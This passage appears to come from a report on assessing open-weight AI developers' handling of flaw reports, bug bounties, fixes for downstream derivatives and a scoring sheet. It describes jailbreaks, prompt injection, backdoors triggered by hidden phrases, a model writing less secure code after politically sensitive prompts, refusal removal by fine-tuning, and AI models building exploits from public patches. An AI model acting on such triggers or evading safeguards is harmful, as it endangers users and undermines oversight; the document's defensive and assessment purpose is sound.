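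China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. They cite version 3.0 but call it 2.0 in their text, so some of these points may come from the earlier edition.

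None of these rules requires a developer to approve hosting a model separately from offering its weights for download, and only the Code calls for measurable risk levels. A developer that meets the legal minimum should therefore avoid a low mark for missing documents, but this alone should not earn it a high mark for the release decision. A developer below a computing threshold should get full credit if it follows the same practices voluntarily.

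## Checking how reports of flaws are received and handled

Outsiders will find flaws in a model after its release, however careful the developer was. A flaw is any defect in a model or its files that can cause harm, from a bug that lets a file take over a computer to a tendency to give unsafe answers. Software companies have spent decades learning to handle reports of security flaws. It is easier to check how a model developer handles reports than to check most other safety practices, because an assessor can send in a report and see what happens.

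### The procedure for software

Most software companies ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and the company prepares a fix before anyone publishes the details. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, covers how a company receives reports and publishes warnings. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work inside the company. A typical case goes like this, with details from the policy that OpenAI (2025) publishes for its own products:

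1. The company publishes a contact, such as a web form or an email address in a file called security.txt.
2. It acknowledges the report. OpenAI aims to do this within three business days.
3. Its security staff triage the report, which means confirming that the flaw is real and working out who is affected.
4. They score its severity. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow.
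5. Engineers prepare a fix while the finder keeps the details private.
6. The company reserves an identifier for the flaw in the CVE list.
7. It publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, tells users what to do and credits the finder.

The nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list with support from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It also authorises companies such as OpenAI to assign CVE identifiers themselves. A shared identifier lets developers, users and scanning tools refer to the same flaw unambiguously.

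OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users have to fix themselves, but not to flaws on its own servers. By that logic, a flaw in downloadable weights needs an identifier more than a flaw in a hosted model does, because the people running copies have to act on it. But OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements and other model behaviour.

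### Three groups of flaws

The software procedure suits some reports about models much better than others.

| Group | Documented case | Fit with the software procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code that loads or runs a model | Flair could run code hidden in a model file | Good |
| Unsafe behaviour of the model | DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts | Partial |
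| Dangerous capability | GLM-5 could find vulnerabilities in real software | Poor, because there may be nothing to fix |

In February 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that Flair, a free library for analysing text, loaded model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-3071. A programmer can correct the function that contains it, and users can check whether they have an affected version. An open-weight developer that publishes its own loading code has no reason to skip any step of the procedure for a bug like this.

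The DeepSeek-R1 case is harder to handle because DeepSeek can't trace the flaw to a faulty line of code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This hurts honest programmers, who may never notice. DeepSeek could acknowledge the report, reproduce the result and train a later version to behave better.

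The evidence for a flaw is also statistical. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that a reported problem with a machine learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Suppose a model writes insecure code 20% of the time normally and 30% of the time after a sensitive prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts of each kind would expect 4 failures against 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 of each, the expected failures are 100 against 150. That difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A developer should say how many trials it wants to see, and shouldn't reject a report because the flaw didn't appear when it tried once.

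Open weights make reports of flaws easier to confirm, since the finder and the developer can run the same file with the same settings. A good report gives the hash of the weights, any compression used, the chat template and the version of the software that ran the model. Without these details, the developer may spend days looking for a fault that a third party introduced when compressing the model.

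Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai published the score in its technical report, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it was unrelated to any risk assessment. An outsider who reported this ability to Z.ai would be repeating what the company had already publicized. Removing the ability through training would also take it away from people who use the model to secure their own software.

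A report about capability is more useful when it shows that a model can do more than its developer believed. The developer should then revise its risk assessment, warn the likely targets and consider the finding before the next release. This requires whoever reads incoming reports to have a way to reach the people who approve releases, and an assessor can ask who reads the reports.

Some reports call for both a fix and a new assessment of the model's risks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle in adversarial tests that covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. DeepSeek could train a later version to refuse more reliably, but the model would still have the underlying knowledge, so a full response would also reconsider how dangerous the model is without its refusals.

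### How the CVE programme treats model behaviour

Model behaviour seldom gets a CVE identifier. In October 2025, a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get one. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built on models. The CVE programme does issue identifiers for flaws in those applications. For example, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the GitLab software development platform. The flaw let an attacker read private material through prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model processes). The record lists the affected versions, so GitLab's customers could tell whether to upgrade.

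NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this division. NVIDIA thinks a CVE should describe a specific, fixable weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Every model is open to some jailbreak, so a separate entry for each would add noise. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model with a backdoor planted by poisoning its training data.

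This argument is persuasive for ordinary jailbreaks but less so for the DeepSeek-R1 finding, which concerns one model and would help users decide whether to rely on its code. NVIDIA publishes open models, so it has an interest in keeping model flaws off the CVE list. It also wants application builders to defend against bad model behaviour, but they can do so only if they hear about it. A developer could tell them without the CVE programme by keeping a dated, numbered list of known behavioural flaws on the model's download page.

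Severity scores have a similar gap, since CVSS was not built for a model that gives dangerous advice one time in fifty. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that companies need a common scale because nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks and they have to decide which to deal with first. Some organisations have made their own scales. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a programme backed by Mozilla, grades findings by what an exploit can do, how reproducible it is and how widely it affects deployed systems. Developers of open-weight models should grade findings without assuming that any filter is running.

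The CVE programme has recently given AI companies a larger role in reporting flaws they find in other people's software. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, they must contact the supplier first. If the supplier can't assign identifiers itself and nobody else has done so, they can publish a record after 72 hours. If an open-weight developer leaves its security mail unread for three days, a record of a flaw in its loading code could be published before the developer sees the report.

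### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that companies have mostly handled vulnerability reports voluntarily. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities. The full product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

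According to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send the main notification. There is a further deadline of 14 days, which for a vulnerability runs from when a fix or workaround becomes available. A vulnerability triggers this duty only if it is actively exploited. TechTarget explains that this means attackers have used it in the real world, which excludes routine bugs. Most of the reports that a model developer receives would therefore not trigger the duty.

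The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as software foundations, that support open-source projects over the long term without being their manufacturers. OpenSSF says that stewards must have a security strategy, report vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but don't have all the duties of a manufacturer. Their reporting duties probably start in December 2027, when Article 24, which extends part of the manufacturers' reporting duty to stewards, begins to apply. TechTarget says that they started in September 2026, as manufacturers' did, but the duty that began that month comes from Article 14, which covers manufacturers' reports.

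It is unclear whether the Act covers model weights. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of software, which depends on the words "computer code". A program that loads and runs a model clearly fits that definition. Weights determine what the program does, but they are numbers produced by training rather than instructions someone wrote. The European Commission published guidance on the Act's scope and on open-source software in July 2026, but the risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

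An assessor shouldn't mark a developer down for believing that bare weights fall outside the Act. But a company that sells software in the EU that contains its model should be able to show who would send the 24-hour warning.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper led by Shayne Longpre of MIT with researchers at MIT, Stanford and a dozen other institutions, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Its recommendations, summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), are a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal protection for testers, and a centre that coordinates reports across companies. Longpre complained that reports either got lost in a developer's inbox or ended up on social media as public shaming.

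The standard form has made the most progress. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously. Most collected little more about the affected system than the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version and how the person had accessed it. The paper found little sign that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

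*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, the team's own system, which has six required fields and produces one report that the finder can send to many organisations. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few of them. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. The team also consulted Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, but not Mistral or any Chinese developer. It has yet to add a way to track a flaw through fine-tuned derivatives, the feature most needed for open-weight models.

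Legal protection has advanced more slowly. Many companies' terms of use discourage outsiders from probing their models, and testers may risk being sued or losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research, a standard promise that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety as well as security.

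People who test a downloaded model need this protection less, because they have no account to lose and a permissive licence such as MIT already lets them run and modify the model. The promise still matters for testing the developer's hosted service and models under custom licences. It takes only a paragraph in the developer's security policy, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

The coordination centre is the least developed of the proposals, though FLARE-AI's routing does part of its job. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a centre could label reports and let organisations subscribe to the labels. For example, Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3". A company that runs a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 could subscribe to the same label to hear about flaws its model may have inherited.

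### Bug bounties at open-weight developers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The other five companies in its index had some kind of programme:

| Company | What the programme pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that reliably defeat its biological safeguards, and security bugs | $35,000 |
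| OpenAI | The same kind of jailbreak in GPT-5.5, from April to June 2026 | $25,000 |
| Google | Security and abuse problems in its AI products | $20,000 |
| Meta | Privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data | $30,000 |
| xAI | Ordinary security bugs, with model behaviour excluded | $20,000 |

The institute's indicator mainly concerns model behaviour, so a blank entry doesn't mean that a company ignores security reports. Mistral AI has a vulnerability disclosure programme for its products, though its contact page mentions no reward and sends "general bugs" to customer support. Someone who found that a Mistral model gave dangerous answers would have to guess whether to report it to the programme or to customer support. Alibaba has long run a security response centre for ordinary vulnerabilities, and an assessor should ask whether it accepts reports about Qwen weights.

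DeepSeek has shown that it can act on a report. The security company Wiz found a serious vulnerability in DeepSeek's platform, and Brodsky's *DeepSeek's rise prompts essential security dialogue* quotes Wiz as saying that DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure". But that flaw was in DeepSeek's own service, where one repair protected everyone. Z.ai's channels for receiving reports are less clear. Any of the four may have opened a bounty since June, so the finding should be checked again before anyone scores it.

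These gaps are common across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bounty and 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, although only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one. Policies often exclude unsafe behaviour. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Companies explained such exclusions by saying that the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable impact or could not be reproduced consistently. Among other reasons, Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

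### Is a bounty a fair requirement?

A bounty does less for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. It gives outsiders permission to test a closed model, and the company can act on what they find for all its users at once. Anyone can test a downloaded model without permission, and paying for jailbreaks after release does little to prevent misuse, since a user who wants harmful answers can remove the model's refusals. Some common bounty categories also don't apply to open weights. One is model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers. In Piao and colleagues' study, nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, but nobody needs to extract weights that are already public.

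Besides giving people freedom to test, a developer can pay them for the flaws they find, which compensates them for their time and gives them a reason to tell the developer before making the flaws public. The best time for an open-weight developer to offer these rewards is during a staged release, while it can still strengthen the model or withhold the weights. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 ran for two months, which would fit into such a release. Once the weights are public, the money is better spent on flaws that hurt honest users, such as bugs in loading code, hidden backdoors and insecure generated code.

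The conditions of a bounty matter as much as the money it pays. Anthropic and OpenAI make participants in their jailbreak programmes sign nondisclosure agreements. This is defensible for a hosted model, which the company can fix on its own. For a downloaded model, the companies running copies also have to act, and a permanent ban on publishing could keep them from learning about the flaw. An assessor should give no credit for a bounty with such a ban.

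A bounty is meant to produce a working channel and a useful response, so it would be fairer to require those and treat the bounty itself as a bonus. A small team that answers its email could then score better than a large company whose generous bounty excludes model behaviour.

### Sending a test report

| Measure | How to check it | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Search the website, download page and code repository | Easy to find, with a stated route for unsafe behaviour |
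| Acknowledgement | Send a report | Three business days |
| Triage | Record when a person confirms the flaw or explains a rejection | Two to three weeks |
| Freedom to publish | Read the policy | The finder may publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days |
| Public record | Compare confirmed flaws with the developer's advisories | A dated entry for each, with the affected versions |

These standards are achievable. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI usually triages a report in about a day and resolves it in about three weeks. Some of the policies that Piao and colleagues read promised only to reply as soon as possible.

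The test report should describe a real flaw, such as a minor bug in the loading code or a repeatable failure to refuse a harmful request. An invented flaw would waste the time of security staff, who already have too much to read. The CVE Program (2026) heard at a forum in July that AI tools are increasing the number of reports and the work at every later stage. The assessor should send a similar report to every developer, in the company's working language as well as English, and avoid public holidays. Sending two or three reports over several months is also fairer than judging a company by one message that may have been lost.

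Public records can add to this small sample. Many open-weight developers take questions on GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone can see when a user raised a problem and whether an employee replied. The assessor has to count the reports that nobody answered. Suppose a developer received ten reports, answered six of them after 1, 1, 2, 2, 8 and 12 days, and ignored four. The median response time is two days for the answered reports, but ten days for all ten if the ignored ones count as slower than the rest.

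Assessors should give almost no credit for an automatic reply sent within seconds. They should measure response time up to the point when a person shows that they have understood the flaw, for example by reproducing it, asking a sensible question or explaining why the company won't act.

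## Checking whether fixes reach people who already downloaded the model

After a developer confirms a flaw and prepares a fix, the people running its model still have to install the fix. Software companies have struggled for decades to get users to install fixes, even though most users want them.

### Log4Shell, years after the fix

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, let attackers take control of servers remotely. The maintainers published a fixed version within days, but many people kept downloading the old ones. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* cites figures from the security company Sonatype showing that 43% of downloads soon after the disclosure were vulnerable versions. Cloud Wars reported that the share was one in four a year later. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*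 puts the share at about 13% for 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

The decline seems to have stalled. SC Media UK's *Vulnerable Instances of Log4J Still Being Used* gave the same 13% almost three years after the disclosure, though it described the figure as a share of installations. Downloads are an imperfect measure because one company may download the same file many times, but the download figures are probably not far off. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that Contrast Security, which monitors programs in use, found vulnerable copies in 12% of Java applications in late 2024.

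A lack of fixes explains very little of this, since Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a safer version. Developers copy old settings from one project to the next, or get a component inside another package without knowing it. Upgrading can also take a lot of work. Moving from version 2 of the Java library commons-lang to version 3 means rewriting code, and 99.88% of downloads in the months after a July 2025 fix were still vulnerable. A company whose product depends on how a particular model behaves has a similar reason to stay with the old version.

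### The rising cost of delay

Software projects often publish the code of a fix before they ship it to users, and that code can show attackers where the flaw is. Few attackers used to have the skill to exploit the flaw before users received the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 did so repeatedly. The model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

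The $1,000 excludes the preparatory work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. It spent about the same on Chrome without producing a working attack. The team presented the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped it.

Closed models can also turn patches into working exploits. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, so keeping code private protects people who are slow to update less than it once did.

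Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Ament and colleagues want defenders to keep the fixes themselves private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the attacks took less than two days.

An open-weight developer should follow the same advice for the code that loads its model. When the flaw is in the weights, it also has to be careful about what it publishes. If a phrase activates a hidden backdoor, for example, the first warning should name the affected versions and describe the effect but leave out the phrase, because anyone who knew it could use it against every unfixed copy.

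### Why models are harder to fix

A software update may replace only a few small files, but a corrected model is usually a complete new set of weights. At 8 bits per number, GLM-5.2's roughly 750 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes. A company that has built a product on the old weights has to download the new ones and test the product again. The correction may change answers the product relies on, so even an honest user can have a good reason to delay switching.

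Correcting the original model usually doesn't fix models fine-tuned from it, because they have their own copies of the weights. The maker of a fine-tuned model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, which requires the training examples, the settings and the computing power. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model two years ago may no longer have any of these. Someone who merged several models has to watch for fixes to each of them.

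Old copies also continue to work, since weights files do not expire, and hostile users will keep them. An assessor should therefore ask whom a fix is meant to protect. If it removes a backdoor or stops the model from writing insecure code, the number of honest users who install it is a good measure of success. If it strengthens refusals, wide adoption will reduce accidental harm but do little to stop people determined to misuse the model.

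One flaw can also affect many products at once. Tse and colleagues warn that because a few base models support a large share of applications, an unfixed flaw could cause connected failures.

### How derivatives lose touch with the original

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that families of derivatives vary widely in size and structure. When they compared the models' descriptions and other recorded details, two models made from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

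Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly one kind of information disappears. Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as surveillance or making malware, and expect the makers of derivatives to repeat the restriction. The team took 1,916 original models with such terms and looked for public evidence of restrictions in 133,812 of their descendants, using data from October 2025. The share that still showed a restriction roughly halved every 1.31 steps of derivation:

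share after h steps ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also report a "governance horizon" of seven steps, at which at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence to show which restrictions apply. Evidence was often missing at earlier steps too. Only 38% of models one step from the original had enough. The share was above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

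Python packages on PyPI did better. On a scale where 1 is a strict licence and 0 a fully permissive one, the average for packages that depended on strictly licensed code fell to 0.53 after one step, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 from the second step to the fifth. The comparison is rough because the Hugging Face figures measure something different. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the contrast arises because packages list their dependencies in a form that programs can read, while the maker of a derivative has to choose to restate the original terms.

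Losing a restriction is different from missing a fix, because someone who drops a restriction may dislike it but be glad to install a fix. The results are still not encouraging, since copying a licence takes a minute and applying a fix to a derivative could take days. Missing records also directly obstruct fixes, because a developer can't warn the maker of a derivative it doesn't know about.

Even more information disappears when people build models into applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* counted 2,104 links between applications and models that had a complete licence and copyright notice, and found that only 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice.

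### How long people keep old models

Nobody seems to have measured how often people download a model on Hugging Face after its developer has replaced it. The nearest evidence is *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 323 open-source software projects that use downloaded models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (about 14%), and changed their software libraries three times as often. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones. The sample favoured mature, active projects, so neglected ones may be even slower to change models.

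Model popularity changes much faster. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that the list of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed by about half from one snapshot to the next. New users may therefore choose a corrected model fairly soon, while existing products keep the flawed one.

An assessor can fill part of this gap with Hugging Face's count of each model's downloads over the past 30 days. If the corrected version had 300,000 downloads and the flawed version had 100,000, a quarter of recent downloads were of the flawed version. Sonatype uses the same measure for Log4j. The comparison works only if the two versions have separate pages, and it doesn't cover copies that people already have.

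### What a developer can still do

| Measure | Evidence that the developer did it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned releases with change notes | Each version has a permanent name, a hash, and test results from before and after the change | Users can stay on the old version |
| Advisories | Dated warnings name the affected versions and go to anyone who subscribes | Users of a derivative may never see them |
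| Withdrawal notices | The old model's page gives the reason and links to a replacement | Existing copies still work |
| Support periods | The developer published an end date at release and has fixed an older version since | People may use the model after support ends |
| Corrective add-on weights | The developer published the file with tests on the original and on popular derivatives | It may not work on every derivative |
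| Tracing derivatives | The developer has a list of derivatives and records of messages to their makers | It finds only public copies |
| Agreements with hosting platforms | There are written terms and a past case with dates | Each agreement covers one platform |

A new version number alone is weak evidence that a model has changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that weight files changed between major versions in only 50% of models. Replacing weights without changing the name is worse, because users can't easily tell which version they have. Change notes should describe how the model's behaviour has changed, including anything it now does worse, so that companies can decide what to retest.

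When a flaw endangers users, the developer should remove the files but keep the page, with a withdrawal notice that lists the files' hashes so people can recognise their copies. Deleting the whole repository would remove the notice too, and could let an attacker take over the name. For a milder flaw, it may be better to leave the files up with a prominent warning, since some products download a model automatically and researchers need old versions to repeat their experiments.

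During the support period, the developer should fix the version people use. Telling them to move to its latest model isn't enough, as commons-lang shows, because moving may take far more work than applying a fix. A year of support seems a reasonable minimum given how quickly developers replace their models, though a hospital might need longer. A small team that can offer only three months should say so at release.

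A fix can be easier to distribute as a small set of add-on weights, usually a low-rank adapter. The adapter changes a large grid of weights by adding the product of two much thinner grids. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, less than 1% as many. The maker of a derivative could try the adapter without repeating the fine-tuning. But the derivative's weights differ from the original's, so the fix may fail or cause new faults. The developer should test it on the most popular derivatives and on compressed copies before recommending it for them.

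### Finding derivatives by fingerprint

Many people who publish a derivative don't name the model they started from. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that remains after modification, so it can reveal where the model came from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses fingerprints to fill in details missing from models' pages. A developer could use them to find people who need a warning.

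The research has mostly used small models and short family trees. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested its method on 160 descendants of language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) used public descendants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) used five trees built for the study, four with seven models and one with nine. These tests don't show that fingerprints would work on a model a hundred times larger after several changes by different people.

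Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat such methods with some effort. Fingerprints will therefore be more useful for finding people who forgot to name the original model than those who want to hide it. To check a developer's tracing, an assessor could choose ten public derivatives whose origin is known and see how many are on the developer's list.

### How many derivatives might receive a fix

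An invented example shows how quickly the numbers fall. Suppose a model has 1,000 derivatives, people still maintain 40% of them, and half of those maintainers install the fix:

1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 200

The other 800 derivatives keep the flaw. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has established typical values for either percentage.

The developer can do little about abandoned derivatives, but it can make the fix easier for active maintainers to apply. If clear instructions and a well-tested adapter raised the share of these maintainers who apply it from 50% to 75%, the fix would reach 300 derivatives. Later generations are harder to reach. If a derivative of a derivative could get the fix only through its parent, and the same 20% adoption rate held at each step, 4% of the second generation would receive it.

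Counting derivatives can also make the outcome look worse than it is, because people use some far more than others. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 account for 90% of all use, in equal shares, and 16 of those 20 receive the fix. The fix then covers at least 72% of use, even though 80% of derivatives still have the flaw. A developer with limited time should contact the makers of the most popular derivatives first, and an assessor should ask for both the share of derivatives fixed and the share of use covered.

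### What hosting platforms should do

Hosting platforms can warn people whom the developer can't identify. Sonatype advises companies to set their internal package stores to warn about or block a vulnerable version once a fix exists. Hugging Face could similarly place a warning on a flawed model and on every derivative that names it as a base. Its existing records of base models make this partly possible, but most models don't name a base.

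Xu and colleagues simulated rules that might improve such records. Under one rule, a model with no clear terms inherited its ancestors' terms. This did not change the seven-step horizon when the platform enforced the rule on fewer than half of the unclear models, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. Under another rule, every unclear model had to declare its terms, and the platform treated it as restricted if it had nothing to inherit. The horizon then averaged 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, though outcomes at 75% varied very widely.

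The simulation was about licences, but it suggests a rule for fixes as well. Platforms should require everyone who uploads a model to name its base model or state that they trained it from scratch. Some people will lie, so platforms should check these statements for at least the most popular models.

A developer should arrange the rest with each platform before release. The agreement should name a contact, set a deadline (perhaps one day) for posting an urgent warning, and specify whether the platform will block new uploads of withdrawn files. Blocking by hash stops only exact copies. The developer also needs agreements with the other major sites that host its model, such as GitHub or ModelScope, because a warning on Hugging Face won't appear there.

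### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

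Very few makers of derivatives would reach that threshold. The model in the earlier example uses 40 billion parameters per token and needed about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 6 × 40 billion × 300 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 33,000 times fewer than the threshold, yet could still remove the model's refusals. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model more dangerous, although the broader test of capabilities and systemic risk might still apply.

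Most people who modify a model will probably not count as providers of a general-purpose model, though they may have other duties if they sell a product that uses it. The original developer keeps its duties. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code therefore encourages developers to provide clear documentation and tell downstream users about risks.

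Tse and colleagues think it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies which distribute open-weight models commercially should be legally responsible for foreseeable harm, in proportion to their role. It bases this proposal on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software.

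The fairest way to divide the work of a fix is to give each party the part it is best placed to do. The original developer should prepare the fix, test it and tell everyone it can reasonably find. The maker of a derivative should name the base model, pass on warnings, and either update the derivative or mark it as abandoned. Whoever runs a copy has to install the fix, because nobody else can. An assessor should mark a developer down if it sent no warnings, but not if it sent them and the maker of a derivative ignored them.

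A company that charges for access to a derivative should do more of this work than a hobbyist who gives one away. The company has revenue to pay for testing, knows who its customers are, and can deliver a fix to all of them at once by updating the copy it runs.

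## Turning the findings into a score

The checks so far fall into six parts, and an assessor can score each part from 0 to 4 on a single page. These scores measure practice, meaning how well the developer did what was within its power. The assessor records exposure, the risk that remains once the weights are public, on a separate line at the bottom of the page, with a date and the comparison models.

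### The score sheet

| Part | Evidence for 0 | Evidence for 2 | Evidence for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Nobody can confirm that the files come from the developer | The developer's website links to the account, and the release has published hashes, a safe file format and a named base model | Also a valid signature on every file, a bill of materials, a training record and an account of most of the training data |
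| Testing | The developer ran no tests for dangerous capabilities, or tested only its hosted product | Results for the bare weights from before release, with methods and comparison models | Also a tampering test before release, and outside testers who had the weights and could publish freely |
| Lasting safeguards | The only safeguards are in the hosted service | A report on how well refusals survive jailbreaks and ordinary fine-tuning, and a recommended classifier for hosts | Outsiders tried hard to remove a safeguard, and the worst published result still shows a large benefit |
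| Release decision | No policy and no stated reason for publishing the weights | A policy older than the test results, a separate decision on the download and a written reason | Also a threshold for stopping, and a body that has delayed or changed a release |
| Flaw handling | No contact, or no human reply to repeated reports | A person replies within days, and the policy covers unsafe behaviour | Also a public list of confirmed flaws, freedom for finders to publish, and a route to the people who approve releases |
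| Fixes | The developer replaces files without notice, or leaves a dangerous flaw without a warning | Permanent version names, change notes and withdrawal notices | Also a support period that the developer has honoured, and fixes tested on popular derivatives |

A developer with only part of the evidence for a 2 gets a 1, and one that falls between a 2 and a 4 gets a 3. The assessor explains each score in a sentence and links to the evidence. A promise about future releases can earn at most 1 in any part, so a company with excellent promises in all six parts that hasn't yet kept any of them would average 1.00.

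### Smaller demands for less capable models

The sheet as written is for the most capable open-weight models. To place a model, the assessor compares its dangerous abilities, with refusals removed, to those of a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model at the start of the year. A model that matches the reference in any risk area belongs in the high band. One with some dangerous ability, but less than the reference in every area, goes in the middle band, and one with very little goes in the low band. Three parts then ask for less:

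| Part | Low band | Middle band |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2: scores on a few standard tests. 4: also scores for a fine-tuned copy, and a reason for stopping there | 2: results for the bare weights before release. 4: also a tampering test and an outside review of the methods |
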